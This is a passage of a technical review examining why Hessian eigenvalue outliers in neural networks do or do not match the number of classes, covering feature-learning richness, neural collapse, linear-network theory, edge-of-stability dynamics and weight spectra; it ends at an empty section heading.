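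The full networks behaved in much the same way. Atanasov and colleagues found that the sharpness rose to about $2/\eta$ when the loss dropped in every task and model. Lazy networks showed no such rise. The hidden layers were already adapting to the task during the plateau, as measured by the score $y^\top K y / (\|K\|\,|y|^2)$, where $K$ contains the inner products of last-layer activations on held-out images and $y$ contains the labels. The score rose before the loss fell, an effect called silent alignment.

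For a convolutional network, the score then fell after the loss drop. The paper attributes this to growth in the smaller singular values of K, which made the denominator increase faster than the numerator. So K is another matrix in which more directions became large after the drop.

### What twenty eigenvalues on 512 images can show

The time panels show only the top twenty eigenvalues, so they would miss a gap further down, which is a real possibility. *Depth, Not Data* (Deng, Liao and colleagues, 2026) proves that linear networks trained on whitened data reach the C² pattern described earlier. With ten equally strong target directions and four layers, a hundred large eigenvalues are followed by a fourfold drop. A plot of the top twenty would look the same whether the network had a hundred clear outliers or none. The evidence supports more than ten large eigenvalues but doesn't show how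 many there are in total.

The end-of-training panel covers every $\gamma$, but its logarithmic axis spans about 14 orders of magnitude, so a twofold gap takes up only 2 percent of its height. The text discusses the number of outliers only at the lazy and rich extremes, so nobody has reported the value of $\gamma$ at which the ten outliers stop being distinct, or whether they merge gradually.

The appendix figures for other networks plot too few eigenvalues to show a gap after the ninth or tenth. They show only the sharpness for a fully connected network with squared error, five eigenvalues for a convolutional network with cross-entropy, and three for a residual network with cross-entropy. The evidence for the disappearance therefore comes from one architecture, one dataset and one loss. The paper reports repeated runs for loss and accuracy, but not for the spectrum.

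The batch of 512 is a further concern, because chance differences among a few images can look like strong directions. If the gradients vary equally in 5,000 directions, random matrix theory places the upper edge of the sampled bulk at $(1+\sqrt{5000/n})^2$ times the true eigenvalue, which is 17 times for n = 512 and 1.7 times for n = 50,000. If one extra direction had three times the variance of the others, it would appear at 3.15 times that eigenvalue with 50,000 images, clearly outside the bulk. With 512 images it would be hidden inside the bulk. But the lazy network kept its ten outliers on the same number of images, so the small batch can only partly explain their disappearance. It could hide outliers in the rich network if that network's gradients have less in common from one image to the next.

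The plots also show the full Hessian without separating G from R. R is negligible in the lazy regime, but in the one-weight model at large $\gamma$ both terms scale as $\gamma^{-2/L}$, so R is small relative to G only when the remaining error is small. If the four-layer model's output is 20 percent short of its target, R is about a fifth as large as G and has the opposite sign. Errors on fresh images never disappear completely, so R may account for part of the size of some large eigenvalues in the rich network. The class-mean and repeated-kernel arguments leave R out.

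### Trained networks that keep their outliers

Ordinary classifiers also learn features, and most of their published spectra have a small group of outliers. Papyan found about ten in VGG11 networks trained on ten-class data, and the fine-tuned ResNet-50 of Vigna and Bontemps had eight. According to *Connecting Parameter Magnitudes and Hessian Eigenspaces at Scale Using Sketched Methods*, several studies have observed that most of the curvature concentrates early in training in a tiny group of top eigenvectors and largely stays there. This observation is consistent with the rich network's spectrum, since a hundred directions out of millions would still be a tiny group. The counts of eight and ten are harder to reconcile with that spectrum.

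| | Rich network of Atanasov and colleagues | VGG11 of Papyan | ResNet-50 of Vigna and Bontemps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | squared error | cross-entropy | cross-entropy |
| Training data | each image once | up to 350 passes | pretrained on ImageNet, fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 |
| Images used for the spectrum | 512 | 1,360 or 50,000 | 128 |
| Eigenvalues examined | 20 | whole spectrum | 10 |
| Outliers | no distinct group | about ten | eight |

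**Richness and parameterization.** Richness is probably the most important difference, but the table omits it because the other two papers do not report $\gamma$. Under the scaling that gives the usual tangent-kernel limit, the output is $\sqrt N$ times as large as in the experiment's scaling at $\gamma = 1$, so a network of width $N$ corresponds to $\gamma = 1/\sqrt N$, or about 0.04 at width 512. The rich time panel uses $\gamma = 10^4$, more than 200,000 times as high. The conversion is rough for standard classifiers, which use a slightly different scaling and can move far from their starting point over a long training run. Still, a network can learn useful features at values of $\gamma$ far below $10^4$. For such networks, the most relevant part of the experiment is the range of $\gamma$ from about 0.01 to 1, where the paper gives no outlier count.

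The choice of loss function could change which directions dominate, because cross-entropy gives little weight to examples that the network already classifies with confidence, whereas squared error weights all examples equally in G. But squared error does not remove outliers by itself, since the lazy network had ten of them with that loss. The small two-cluster networks of 2016 also had the same number of outliers under either loss.

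After hundreds of passes over its training images, a network fits nearly all of them, and its representations of images in the same class can become almost identical. The gradients for those images then become similar too, which strengthens the class means and reduces the scatter around them. The convolutional network in the richness experiment saw each image once and reached roughly 80 percent test accuracy at best, so its training may have stopped long before its representations could become this similar.

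The richness experiment kept the learning rate constant, and the rich networks ended with a sharpness near $2/\eta$. Many standard runs lower the learning rate towards the end of training, and in the CIFAR-10 runs described earlier, the large eigenvalues shrank markedly when it dropped. Atanasov and colleagues repeated their learning-rate sweeps with warm-up and decay and found the same scaling with $\gamma$, but they don't show spectra for those runs.

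Papyan's larger samples would make weak outliers easier to see, but sample size can't be the whole explanation, because the ResNet-50's eight outliers were clear on only 128 images.

### Replications

As of December 2026, no published work appears to have repeated the comparison. The closest papers from 2026, by Arjevani, Singh and colleagues, Deng and colleagues, and Vigna and Bontemps, do not vary $\gamma$.

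The experiment would be easy to replicate. The code is public, and a run on the million generated digits takes about 15 seconds on an A100 GPU. One could train the same network at $\gamma = 10^{-5}$, 0.1, 1 and $10^4$ under both losses, then compute the 200 largest eigenvalues of H and of G, first on 512 images and then on 50,000. A gap after the hundredth eigenvalue would point to the C² pattern of linear networks. If ten outliers reappeared on the larger sample, the small batch was too small to show them. If they reappeared in G but not in H, the residual term was responsible for their absence from H.

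## How learned features can multiply the large eigenvalues

Ten outliers can stop being distinct because they shrink into the bulk or because other eigenvalues grow just as large. Atanasov and colleagues found that many Hessian eigenvalues of their feature-learning network grew during training. Three processes could produce this, separately or together. Training can make the gradients of different classes less alike, it can enlarge the weights, and it can hold the largest eigenvalues at the limit set by the learning rate while others catch up. Each process accounts for a different part of the observation.

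### Separating the classes

The block-kernel example has 1,000 training images in ten equal classes, and ten outputs that share one kernel. Let the kernel value be 1 on the diagonal, a between two images of the same class and b between images of different classes. Under squared error the Gauss-Newton term G then has three groups of eigenvalues:

- ten of $(1 + 99a + 900b)/1000$, the outliers;
- ninety of $(1 + 99a - 100b)/1000$, the intermediate group;
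- 9,900 of $(1-a)/1000$, the bulk.

Subtracting the second expression from the first leaves exactly b, so the gap between the outliers and the intermediate group is the similarity that images share across classes. The gap closes if training removes that similarity.

| a (same class) | b (different classes) | Ten outliers | Ninety intermediate | Bulk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5104 | 0.0104 | 0.0004 |
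| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2404 | 0.0404 | 0.0004 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.0604 | 0.0604 | 0.0004 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

In the last row, images of the same class have identical gradients, and the gradients of images from different classes have nothing in common. The ten outliers and the ninety intermediate eigenvalues have merged into one group of 100, and every other eigenvalue is zero. The third row shows that this merger only requires b to be zero, even if gradients within a class are not identical.

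The calculation assumes that the kernel still repeats over the outputs. In a wide lazy network this follows from the random weights of the last layer, but feature learning replaces those weights with learned ones, so the argument no longer applies. Class separation multiplies the outliers only if every logit stays sensitive to every class. If the gradient of the "cat" logit were zero on every picture that is not a cat, and likewise for the other classes, only ten of the hundred combinations of logit and class would keep an eigenvalue of 0.1, and the network would have ten outliers again.

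In ordinary trained networks the gradients do not separate this far. Fort and Ganguli found that after training, gradients of the same logit were still similar across inputs, regardless of the inputs' classes, which corresponds to a b well above zero. This is consistent with the ten or so outliers that such networks usually keep. There seems to be no published measurement of b at $\gamma = 10^4$. The closest evidence is the alignment score of Atanasov and colleagues, which rose before the loss fell. This shows that the last hidden layer was already arranging images by class, but the score does not measure how much similarity remained between the classes.

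### Neural collapse and a group of C² eigenvalues

Something similar to the last row of the table happens in real training. When a classifier keeps training long after it has fitted its data, the last-layer representations of images in the same class tend to converge to their mean. Papyan et al. (2020) named this neural collapse, and later work found a similar structure in earlier layers. Garrod and Keating (2024) worked out the resulting Hessian spectrum in *Unifying Low Dimensional Observations in Deep Learning*.

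Their model keeps only the last layers of the network. It lets training set the representation of each example to any vector, because a large enough network could produce any vectors it needed. L linear layers, each at least C units wide, turn these vectors into logits. The loss is squared error plus a small penalty on the squared size of the weights and of the free vectors. If the penalty is below a threshold, the best solutions show collapse at every layer, meaning that all examples of a class share one vector, the C class vectors at each layer are perpendicular and equally long, and the weights align with them.

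Now take one of the linear layers, with weight matrix W. Let $h_i$ be the vector that enters it on example i, and let A be the product of all later weight matrices. The logits are $AWh_i$, which is linear in W, so the residual term is zero for this layer. The second derivatives of the loss with respect to W are then

$$H_W = A^\top A \;\otimes\; \frac1n\sum_i h_i h_i^\top .$$

The symbol ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which builds a large matrix out of two small ones. The large matrix's eigenvalues are all the products of one eigenvalue from the first matrix with one from the second. The second matrix is an average of n terms, but collapse leaves only C distinct vectors, so it has C equal nonzero eigenvalues. The first matrix also has C equal nonzero eigenvalues, because A has one row per logit and these rows align with the class means of the next layer. The products give C² equal nonzero eigenvalues,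 and the rest are exactly zero.

Collapse also justifies the assumption about repeated kernels, at least for this layer. The kernel value for logit k on example i and logit l on example j is $(AA^\top)_{kl}\,(h_i\cdot h_j)$. In a collapsed network $AA^\top$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, so the kernel is zero between different logits and the same for every logit. The inner product $h_i\cdot h_j$ has one value within a class and is zero between classes, as in the last row of the table.

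Garrod and Keating also recover Papyan's decomposition. The class-mean part contributes C eigenvalues and the cross-class part contributes C(C−1), but in this model all of them have the same size. Removing either part from the Hessian would still delete the expected number of large eigenvalues. With both parts present, however, a histogram for ten classes would show a single spike of 100 eigenvalues, with no gap after the tenth.

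Extending the result from one layer to a whole network requires stronger assumptions. For all L linear layers together, Garrod and Keating again find C² equal eigenvalues, now L times as large, as the penalty goes to zero. Their theorem for a full network assumes that the depth goes to infinity, that the fraction of layers outside the collapsed part goes to zero, and that all blocks of the Hessian have the same scale. A four-layer convolutional network is far from this limit. With ReLU units between the layers, collapse is not the optimal solution of the model, but training often reaches it, and the single-layer results still hold when it does.

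The experiments support the theory for single layers. In the simplified model with four classes, 16 eigenvalues of one layer's Hessian converged to a common value. Garrod and Keating then trained a ResNet-20 with four additional linear layers on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, and multiplied each of the 100 predicted eigenvectors by the Hessian of the third linear layer. As training progressed, the multiplication came to leave each vector's direction almost unchanged, as it would for a true eigenvector. The agreement was noisier on CIFAR-10, which the network fits less easily.

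With cross-entropy loss, ten classes, small penalties and a collapsed network, the Hessian of a layer instead has one eigenvalue of size β, nine of 0.9β and 71 of 0.1β, and the rest vanish in comparison. So there are still ten large eigenvalues, and the next ones are nine times smaller. The ten large ones come from the softmax matrix. For confident predictions, one of its eigenvalues is ten times as large as the other eight nonzero ones, which adds one strong direction for each class. Garrod and Keating prove this only for single layers, at a critical point that is not the best solution of the cross-entropy model.

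This difference between the losses could explain much of why the published spectra conflict. Papyan trained VGG11 with cross-entropy for hundreds of epochs, and collapse under that loss leaves about ten outliers. Atanasov and colleagues trained their rich network with squared error, under which class separation merges the outliers with the intermediate group.

Full collapse is unlikely in a network that saw each image only once. Partial collapse, in which b is small but images of the same class still differ, would be enough for the merger. It would leave a spread of large eigenvalues rather than exactly equal ones.

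### Growing weights in linear networks

Class separation alone cannot explain why the large eigenvalues grew in the experiment. In the block example, the eigenvalues always add up to 10, so the outliers shrink as the intermediate group rises. Larger weights can make the large eigenvalues grow. Atanasov and colleagues found that the weights of every layer moved by an amount proportional to $\gamma^{1/L}$, which is a factor of ten for four layers and $\gamma = 10^4$. In their one-weight model, a tenfold increase in the weight makes G a million times its initial value.

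The one-weight model has a single large eigenvalue, so it cannot show how many would grow. Linear networks with many inputs and outputs can. Suppose the inputs vary equally in every direction, with variance 1. For two layers the network computes $W_2W_1x$, and changing the weights slightly changes the product $W_2W_1$ by $dW_2\,W_1 + W_2\,dW_1$. It follows that the nonzero eigenvalues of G are those of the operation

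$$E \;\mapsto\; E\,W_1^\top W_1 + W_2W_2^\top E,$$

where E is any matrix with one row per output and one column per input. Let $v_i$ be an input direction that $W_1$ stretches by $\sigma_i(W_1)$, and $u_j$ an output direction that $W_2$ stretches by $\sigma_j(W_2)$. Putting $E = u_jv_i^\top$ into the operation returns the same matrix multiplied by

$$\lambda_{ij} = \sigma_i^2(W_1) + \sigma_j^2(W_2).$$

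This is Singh and colleagues' two-layer formula. It corrects an earlier result that gave the largest eigenvalue as the larger of the two squares instead of their sum. They say the results differ because the earlier analysis treated each layer's part of the Hessian separately, which leaves out how changes in the two layers reinforce each other.

As an example, take 100 inputs, ten outputs and a learned map of rank 10, the smallest rank that can tell ten classes apart with one output each. Let every nonzero squared singular value equal s in both layers. Ten of the 100 input directions pass through $W_1$, and the other 90 map to zero. Each of the ten outputs pairs with each input direction, so G has

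- 10 × 10 = 100 eigenvalues of 2s, and
- 10 × 90 = 900 eigenvalues of s.

The 900 belong to the input directions that Singh and colleagues omit from their count of nonzero eigenvalues.

For L layers that share the same singular values, the formula becomes

$$\lambda_{ij} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sigma_i^{2(\ell-1)}\,\sigma_j^{2(L-\ell)},$$

with one term per layer. If $\sigma_i = \sigma_j = \sigma$, all L terms are equal and the sum is $L\sigma^{2(L-1)}$. If the input direction maps to zero, so that $\sigma_i = 0$, only the first layer's term remains, and the eigenvalue is $\sigma^{2(L-1)}$. The 100 large eigenvalues are therefore L times as large as the other 900, because every layer can change the output along directions that the network already uses, whereas only the first layer can start using a new input direction.

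Deng and colleagues prove that gradient descent leads to this pattern from a suitable starting point. With r equally strong target directions, they find r² eigenvalues in the upper group. If all $d_0$ inputs vary equally, the lower group has $(d_0+d_L-2r)\,r$ eigenvalues, where $d_L$ is the number of outputs. With 100 inputs, ten outputs and r = 10, the upper group has 100 eigenvalues and the lower group has 900. They checked the pattern on a three-layer network with ten inputs, 16 outputs and r = 4, and found 16 large eigenvalues that were about 3 times the size of 72 smaller ones. In networks with two to seven layers, this ratio closely followed the depth, even with a tanh activation after each layer.

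The paper's title, *Depth, Not Data*, describes the ratio better than the count, because depth sets the size of the drop but the task determines r. A ten-class problem with a rank-10 map has 100 eigenvalues in the upper group at any depth.

The two groups stay apart only if the learned directions have similar strengths. For four layers, the theorem of Deng and colleagues requires the largest singular value of a layer to exceed the smallest by less than 26 percent. The whole map is the product of the four layers, so its largest singular value can be up to about 2.5 times its smallest. A network that had learned some class distinctions well and others poorly could easily exceed that ratio, and there would then be no gap between the two groups of eigenvalues.

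Unequal class sizes have a similar but milder effect. Singh and colleagues show that the sharpness of a fitted linear network grows with the share of the most common class. Suppose one of ten classes makes up 20 percent of the data, the other nine make up 8.9 percent each, and a four-layer network fits all the labels. The group of 100 eigenvalues then splits into one of 1.84, eighteen of 1.39 and 81 of 1, relative to the smallest. A plot of the top 20 eigenvalues would show a drop after the nineteenth that doesn't match the number of classes.

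The linear model also predicts when the large eigenvalues should appear. Networks with large $\gamma$ often lower their loss in steps, and in linear networks each step corresponds to learning one or more new directions. When r directions have been learned, r² eigenvalues should be in the upper group, so their number would go through 1, 4, 9, ..., 100. Counting the large eigenvalues before and after each drop in the loss would test this.

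However, the linear model can describe only the later stage of the experiment, because with whitened inputs it does not have ten outliers at the start of training. In a wide linear network with random weights, both $W_1^\top W_1$ and $W_2W_2^\top$ are close to multiples of the identity matrix, so all 1,000 eigenvalues in the example begin nearly equal. Training creates a group of large eigenvalues in this model, whereas in a real network it has to absorb a group that was already there.

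Real images share a common average, so we can extend the example by giving the inputs one direction in which their mean square is 50 instead of 1. We assume that the learned map ignores this direction. At initialization, the ten outputs produce ten outliers 50 times as large as the other eigenvalues. After training a network with L layers, these ten outliers are at $50\,\sigma^{2(L-1)}$ and the new group of 100 eigenvalues is at $L\sigma^{2(L-1)}$. The outliers have grown along with the weights, so with four layers they are still 12.5 times as large as the new group.

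Weight growth alone therefore hides the original outliers only if the shared component of the inputs is weak or the network learns to suppress it, which means a small b in the block example. The inputs also mattered most in the experiments of Singh and colleagues, whose predictions held for unbalanced layers and tanh units but failed for raw inputs.

### The ceiling set by the learning rate

At the edge of stability, the learning rate limits how large the eigenvalues can become, while class separation and weight growth do not. Cohen and colleagues trained a network at a learning rate of 2/200 until the sharpness levelled off at 200, then cut the learning rate to 2/300 at step 6,000. The sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped at the new limit of 300.

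Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, extend an explanation of this that Alex Damian and colleagues gave in 2023. Let x be the distance of the parameters from the valley floor along the top eigenvector, and y the amount by which the sharpness exceeds $2/\eta$. The two quantities approximately follow

$$x_{t+1} = -(1+\eta y_t)\,x_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta\Big(\alpha - \frac{\beta}{2}x_t^2\Big).$$

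Here $\alpha$ is the rate at which ordinary training raises the sharpness, and $\beta$ measures how strongly oscillation lowers it. When y becomes positive, x flips sign at every step and grows. Once $x^2$ exceeds $2\alpha/\beta$, the bracket turns negative and the sharpness falls. When y drops below zero, the oscillation dies down and the cycle begins again.

Small random batches add noise to x. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ along the top eigenvector, the average of $x^2$ changes from step to step as

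$$\mathbb{E}[x_{t+1}^2] = (1+\eta y)^2\,\mathbb{E}[x_t^2] + \eta^2\sigma^2 .$$

In equilibrium, the sharpness neither rises nor falls on average, so $\mathbb{E}[x^2] = 2\alpha/\beta$. For small $\eta y$, solving for y gives

$$y = -\frac{\eta\beta\sigma^2}{4\alpha}.$$

The sharpness then settles below $2/\eta$ by this amount, which explains why it is lower with smaller, noisier batches. Liao and colleagues report that this formula agrees well with networks trained on CIFAR-10. A different quantity, batch sharpness, does settle at $2/\eta$. It is the average curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's gradient.

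*Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) warns that with small batches, the loss can keep oscillating for reasons unrelated to any stability limit, so oscillation alone does not show that a network has reached the edge of stability.

How often the ceiling takes effect depends on the training set-up. In *High dimensional analysis reveals conservative sharpening and a stochastic edge of stability* (2024), the largest Hessian eigenvalue of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR images stayed well below $2/\eta$ at all but the largest learning rate. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, tested language models with up to 787 million parameters. They replaced the loss near a checkpoint with its quadratic approximation, removed the effect of negative curvature, and simulated training to find the learning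 rate at which it became unstable. In one run, the simulation was stable at 0.8 and 1.0 times the actual learning rate but diverged at 1.2 times. Most checkpoints were this close to the limit, except those trained with a sufficiently small batch or learning rate. They also show that under random batches the limit depends on more than the largest eigenvalue of the average Hessian.

The rich networks of Atanasov and colleagues ended training with their largest Hessian eigenvalue near $2/\eta$. However, one of their results with random batches fits the theory of Liao and colleagues. For fully connected networks trained on the generated digits at large $\gamma$, the largest usable learning rate was lower with batches of 16 than with batches of 256.

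The ceiling matters only if the eigenvalues tend to rise towards it. According to *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* (2025), this tendency is stronger for larger datasets, deeper networks and larger batches. In *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026), the sharpness rises only if it would settle above its initial value and the learning rate leaves room for the rise. A lazy network starts at its final sharpness, whereas at large $\gamma$ weight growth strongly increases the sharpness.

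Self-stabilization acts only on the top eigenvector, so other eigenvalues can keep rising after the first has stopped. Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, observed this in a network with two hidden layers of 512 units. They trained it with squared error on the full set of 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs of cars and trucks, at a learning rate of 0.01. When the largest eigenvalue reached the limit of 200, the top three were 200.3, 99.7 and 46.0. Later in training, the second was 93 percent of the first.

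If the third, fourth and later eigenvalues also rise to the limit and stop there, the limit narrows the gap between the largest eigenvalues and those below them. Suppose, hypothetically, that ten eigenvalues would reach 600 and ninety would reach 150 without a limit. With a limit of 200 that doesn't affect the smaller ones, the ten would stop at about 200. They would then be only a third larger than the ninety instead of four times as large, and ordinary variation between eigenvalues could hide that difference. No established theory covers this case. The analyses by Liao and colleagues and by Damian and colleagues both assume that the second eigenvalue stays clearly below the limit.

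The eigenvalues that reach the ceiling need not belong to classes. Kwag and colleagues modified 50 training images by moving them further from the average image of the opposite class. As the sharpness rose, the combined gradient of these images came to point almost entirely along the top eigenvector, although they made up only half a percent of the data. When they moved the images equally far in random directions instead, the alignment collapsed. Once the network had been at the edge for some time, the top eigenvector turned away from the modified images and towards images near the boundary between the two classes.

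A small group of examples can therefore produce a large eigenvalue if their gradients point in similar directions, and different groups can dominate at different times. The number of such groups has no fixed relation to C. The effect weakened as Kwag and colleagues added classes, so it may account for only part of the spectrum in a ten-class network.

The $2/\eta$ ceiling also cannot make the ten outliers disappear by itself. A process such as class separation or weight growth must raise other eigenvalues to the ceiling. In a lazy network with a learning rate near its limit, nothing raises them, so the ten outliers stay distinct even though they too lie close to $2/\eta$.

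### Telling the mechanisms apart

The three mechanisms differ in how many large eigenvalues they produce and in what changes that number. The predictions in the table are for ten classes and four layers. The first two rows describe idealised cases.

| Mechanism | Large eigenvalues | First clear drop | What should change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class separation | 100 of similar size | after the 100th, down to the bulk | cross-entropy restores a drop after the tenth |
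| Weight growth in a linear network | 100 of similar size | after the 100th, about fourfold | a deeper network has a larger drop |
| Ceiling at $2/\eta$ | no fixed number | at no particular rank | a lower learning rate lets the top eigenvalues rise again |

In every row the first twenty eigenvalues are close together, with no distinct drop after the tenth. This implies that the top-twenty plots of Atanasov and colleagues cannot show which mechanism was at work. If either of the first two rows is right, the number of outliers is still linked to the number of classes, but through its square.

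Even if a longer plot showed no gap after the hundredth eigenvalue, the ceiling might not be the cause. Learned directions of unequal strength would also spread out a group of 100 produced by class separation or weight growth. To test for the ceiling, one could train the rich network until its sharpness levels off, then halve the learning rate and continue. If ten eigenvalues then pulled away from the others, the ceiling had been keeping them close to the rest. The test should use squared error, because under cross-entropy the large eigenvalues can shrink when the learning rate drops.

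Training a rich network with cross-entropy would test whether class separation merged the ten outliers with the intermediate group. If it did, the Hessian spectrum should still drop after about the tenth eigenvalue, by up to ninefold if the network is close to collapse.

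## Evidence from Gaussian mixtures, ImageNet and language models

Learning does not always remove outliers. In classification problems simple enough to analyze exactly, it creates them. A trained language model can keep about as many large eigenvalues as its vocabulary has entries, although common words spread these eigenvalues over a wide range of sizes.

### Outliers that training creates

*Spectral Alignment of Stochastic Gradient Descent for High-Dimensional Classification Tasks* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and colleagues, 2023) proves theorems about the Hessian on fresh test data for two classification problems with Gaussian clusters in d dimensions. Each cluster has a centre at distance 1 from the origin and noise of variance 1/λ in every direction, so a large λ means tight clusters. The networks train with cross-entropy loss, using each example once.

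One of the problems is a version of XOR, which no linear classifier can solve. The data form four clusters, with those centred at ±μ in one class and those at ±ν in the other, where μ and ν are perpendicular. The network has a layer of K ReLU units with activations h and a single logit v·h. Because the logit is linear in v, the Hessian block for v is the average of $p(1-p)\,hh^\top$, where p is the predicted probability.

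Before training, the hidden weights point in random directions. With d = 1,000 and λ = 10, a hidden unit's input changes by about 0.03 from one cluster centre to another, while the noise changes it by about 0.3, so the activations carry almost no information about the clusters. The block has one outlier because ReLU activations are never negative and so share a positive mean. This matches the one outlier per output expected from the repeated-kernel argument.

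During training, the hidden weights turn towards μ and ν. The activations then settle near four different vectors, one per cluster, and each vector adds its own direction to the average. In a run with 20 hidden units, four eigenvalues separated from the bulk, so feature learning raised the number of outliers in this block from one to four. This matches the number of clusters, which is larger than the number of outputs or classes in this problem. The 2017 experiments of Sagun and colleagues did not include such a case.

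Training on this problem sometimes produces a poor classifier that recognises only some of the clusters. The probability of this does not vanish as d grows, but it falls exponentially with K. The activations stay small for the clusters the network fails to classify, and the last layer then has fewer than four outliers. In the runs Ben Arous and colleagues plotted, networks that recognised one, two or three clusters developed the same number of outliers in the second-moment matrix of the last layer's gradients. Ben Arous and colleagues suggest that this count could help decide when to stop training.

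The other problem is logistic regression on k clusters with linearly independent centres. After a number of steps proportional to d, each class's weight vector lies almost entirely in the span of the top k eigenvectors of its own Hessian block. This happens because the weight vector and those eigenvectors both lie in the span of the centres, up to an error that shrinks like 1/λ.

For ten equally common classes with perpendicular centres and negligible noise, the nonzero eigenvalues of the cross-entropy Hessian are those of the ten softmax matrices $A_i$, one per class, multiplied by 0.1. When the weights are zero, every class has probability 0.1 and the Hessian has 90 eigenvalues of 0.01. Once the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.5 and splits the rest evenly, ten eigenvalues are 0.028 and eighty are 0.0056. Learning under cross-entropy therefore separates ten outliers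 from a group of 90 equal eigenvalues. Class separation under squared error has the opposite effect, merging ten outliers with 90 other eigenvalues.

The 2023 theorems require λ to be large enough without saying how large. In their 2025 follow-up, Ben Arous and colleagues calculate the threshold exactly. For n examples, k equally common classes with perpendicular centres, and zero initial weights, outliers exist only if

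$$\lambda > \frac{k}{\sqrt{n/d}}.$$

The formula follows from a standard result on random matrices. Each class centre adds variance 1/k along its own direction, on top of noise with variance 1/λ in every direction. This extra variance produces an outlier only if its ratio to the noise variance, λ/k, exceeds $\sqrt{d/n}$. With ten classes and four examples per dimension, λ must be above 5.

If λ is slightly too small, the Hessian starts without outliers but can gain one early in training. The bulk does not move at first, while the curvature along one of the k hidden directions grows until it crosses the bulk's edge. Random initial weights can also add outliers that point along the weights and are unrelated to any class centre, which complicates the count.

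Solving the inequality for n shows that the Hessian must be computed on about $(k/\lambda)^2$ examples per dimension for the outliers to appear. At λ = 10, that is one example per dimension for ten classes and 10,000 for a thousand classes. The second figure is an extrapolation, because the theorem keeps k fixed while d grows, but it suggests that a batch of a few hundred images is much more likely to hide outliers when there are many classes.

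Exact theory does not yet cover problems with as many classes as a language model has vocabulary tokens. Collins-Woodfin and Seroussi (2025), in *Exact Dynamics of Multi-class Stochastic Gradient Descent*, let the number of classes grow only logarithmically with the dimension d, so it doubles when d increases from a thousand to a million. Their equations describe the loss and the learned weights, but not the Hessian spectrum.

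### A negative eigenvalue at the start of feature learning

An eigenvalue can also leave the bulk at its lower end. *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Montanari and Wang, 2026) studies when a two-layer network starts to learn features from n examples in d dimensions. The inputs are Gaussian, and the target depends only on a few hidden directions. Full-batch gradient descent trains only the first layer.

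Suppose the target is $y = (\theta_*\cdot x)^2$ for a hidden direction $\theta_*$. The inputs x and −x have the same target, so their contributions to the gradient cancel along $\theta_*$. Montanari and Wang prove that no fixed number of gradient steps finds such a "hard" direction as n and d grow together. The Hessian can still contain it, because each example enters through the matrix $xx^\top$, which is the same for x and −x.

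In their account, gradient descent first learns what it can from the gradient and ends up near a saddle point. If n/d, the number of examples per dimension, is above a threshold, the Hessian there has an isolated negative eigenvalue whose eigenvector overlaps the hard direction. Below the threshold, no eigenvector overlaps it. For a single neuron with a smooth ReLU-like activation, the predicted threshold for the squared target is about six examples per dimension, close to where training began to succeed in simulations. The best known spectral method needs only half an example per dimension.

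The proof covers only the eigenvalue. Montanari and Wang argue heuristically that gradient descent then escapes along the negative direction, over a time that grows like log d. Their simulations support this. In one run with 17.5 examples per dimension, the training loss fell first, while the test loss stayed near its starting value and fell only after the neuron had aligned with the hidden direction.

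This outlier is unlike the C outliers of a classifier. It is negative, and the Gauss-Newton term G has no negative eigenvalues, so it must come from the residual term R. For wide networks, the formula for these eigenvalues contains only the prediction error times the second derivative of the activation, which is R's contribution. The eigenvector also points to something the network has not learned yet, whereas the class means describe distinctions that a trained network already makes. A plot of only the largest eigenvalues could easily miss this outlier. The rich networks of Atanasov and colleagues, whose loss stayed on a long plateau before dropping, may have had such a direction, but the published spectra are not enough to tell.

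### Outliers in the weights and outliers in the Hessian

Papers on feature learning often plot the singular values of a weight matrix instead of the Hessian eigenvalues. A matrix between two layers of width N has only N singular values, while the Hessian has one eigenvalue per parameter, so the outliers in the two spectra need not match one-to-one.

The squared singular values of a large random matrix follow the Marchenko–Pastur distribution, which is smooth and has a sharp upper edge. Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon (2026), in *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks*, calculate how training changes this distribution. Each gradient step adds a sum of outer products to the weights. If these outer products span few directions compared with the network's width, most singular values keep the same distribution, and a few separate from it once the updates are strong enough.

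In residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 at widths from 256 to 2,048, the bulk of a hidden weight matrix's spectrum stayed in place, and a few outliers moved to nearly the same positions at every width. In the linear networks that Lauditi and colleagues solved exactly, increasing the richness made the weight outliers larger.

Stronger feature learning makes outliers in the weights more prominent, but it left no distinct group of outliers in the Hessian that Atanasov and colleagues studied. The two findings are compatible because each large Hessian eigenvalue in a linear network corresponds to a pair of singular directions, so ten strong directions in the weights produce a hundred large Hessian eigenvalues.

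Networks with many outputs changed more thoroughly. Lauditi and colleagues trained a ResNet18 of width 256 on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. After about 100,000 images, around when the test loss fell, the entire bulk of a first-block weight matrix shifted towards smaller values and developed a tail beyond the random edge. They also trained six-layer GPT-style language models on four billion tokens (words or pieces of words), at widths from 192 to 1,536. A fixed bulk with a few outliers did not describe the trained weights of these models either.

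Lauditi and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of outputs. In a linear network, the first gradient step changes a hidden weight matrix by a product of three matrices, one of which has a row for each of the C outputs, so the change has rank at most C. With ten outputs, that step can affect at most ten of 256 singular directions, and the rest of the bulk stays the same. An ImageNet network has more outputs than its width of 256, and a language model with a vocabulary of about 50,000 has far more outputs than its width of 768. The update can then have full rank, and adding it to the initial weights changes the whole histogram. For a linear network after one step, with C proportional to the width, they derive that the bulk in general no longer follows the Marchenko–Pastur distribution.

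One training step of a linear network is very different from a full ImageNet training run, as they acknowledge. The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet experiments also differ in more than the number of classes, so a fairer comparison would train the same network on the same ImageNet images twice, once with all 1,000 labels and once with the labels merged into ten broad groups. All of these measurements are of weights, so they don't show whether the Hessian of an ImageNet classifier has about 1,000 outliers.

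### Why common classes have larger eigenvalues

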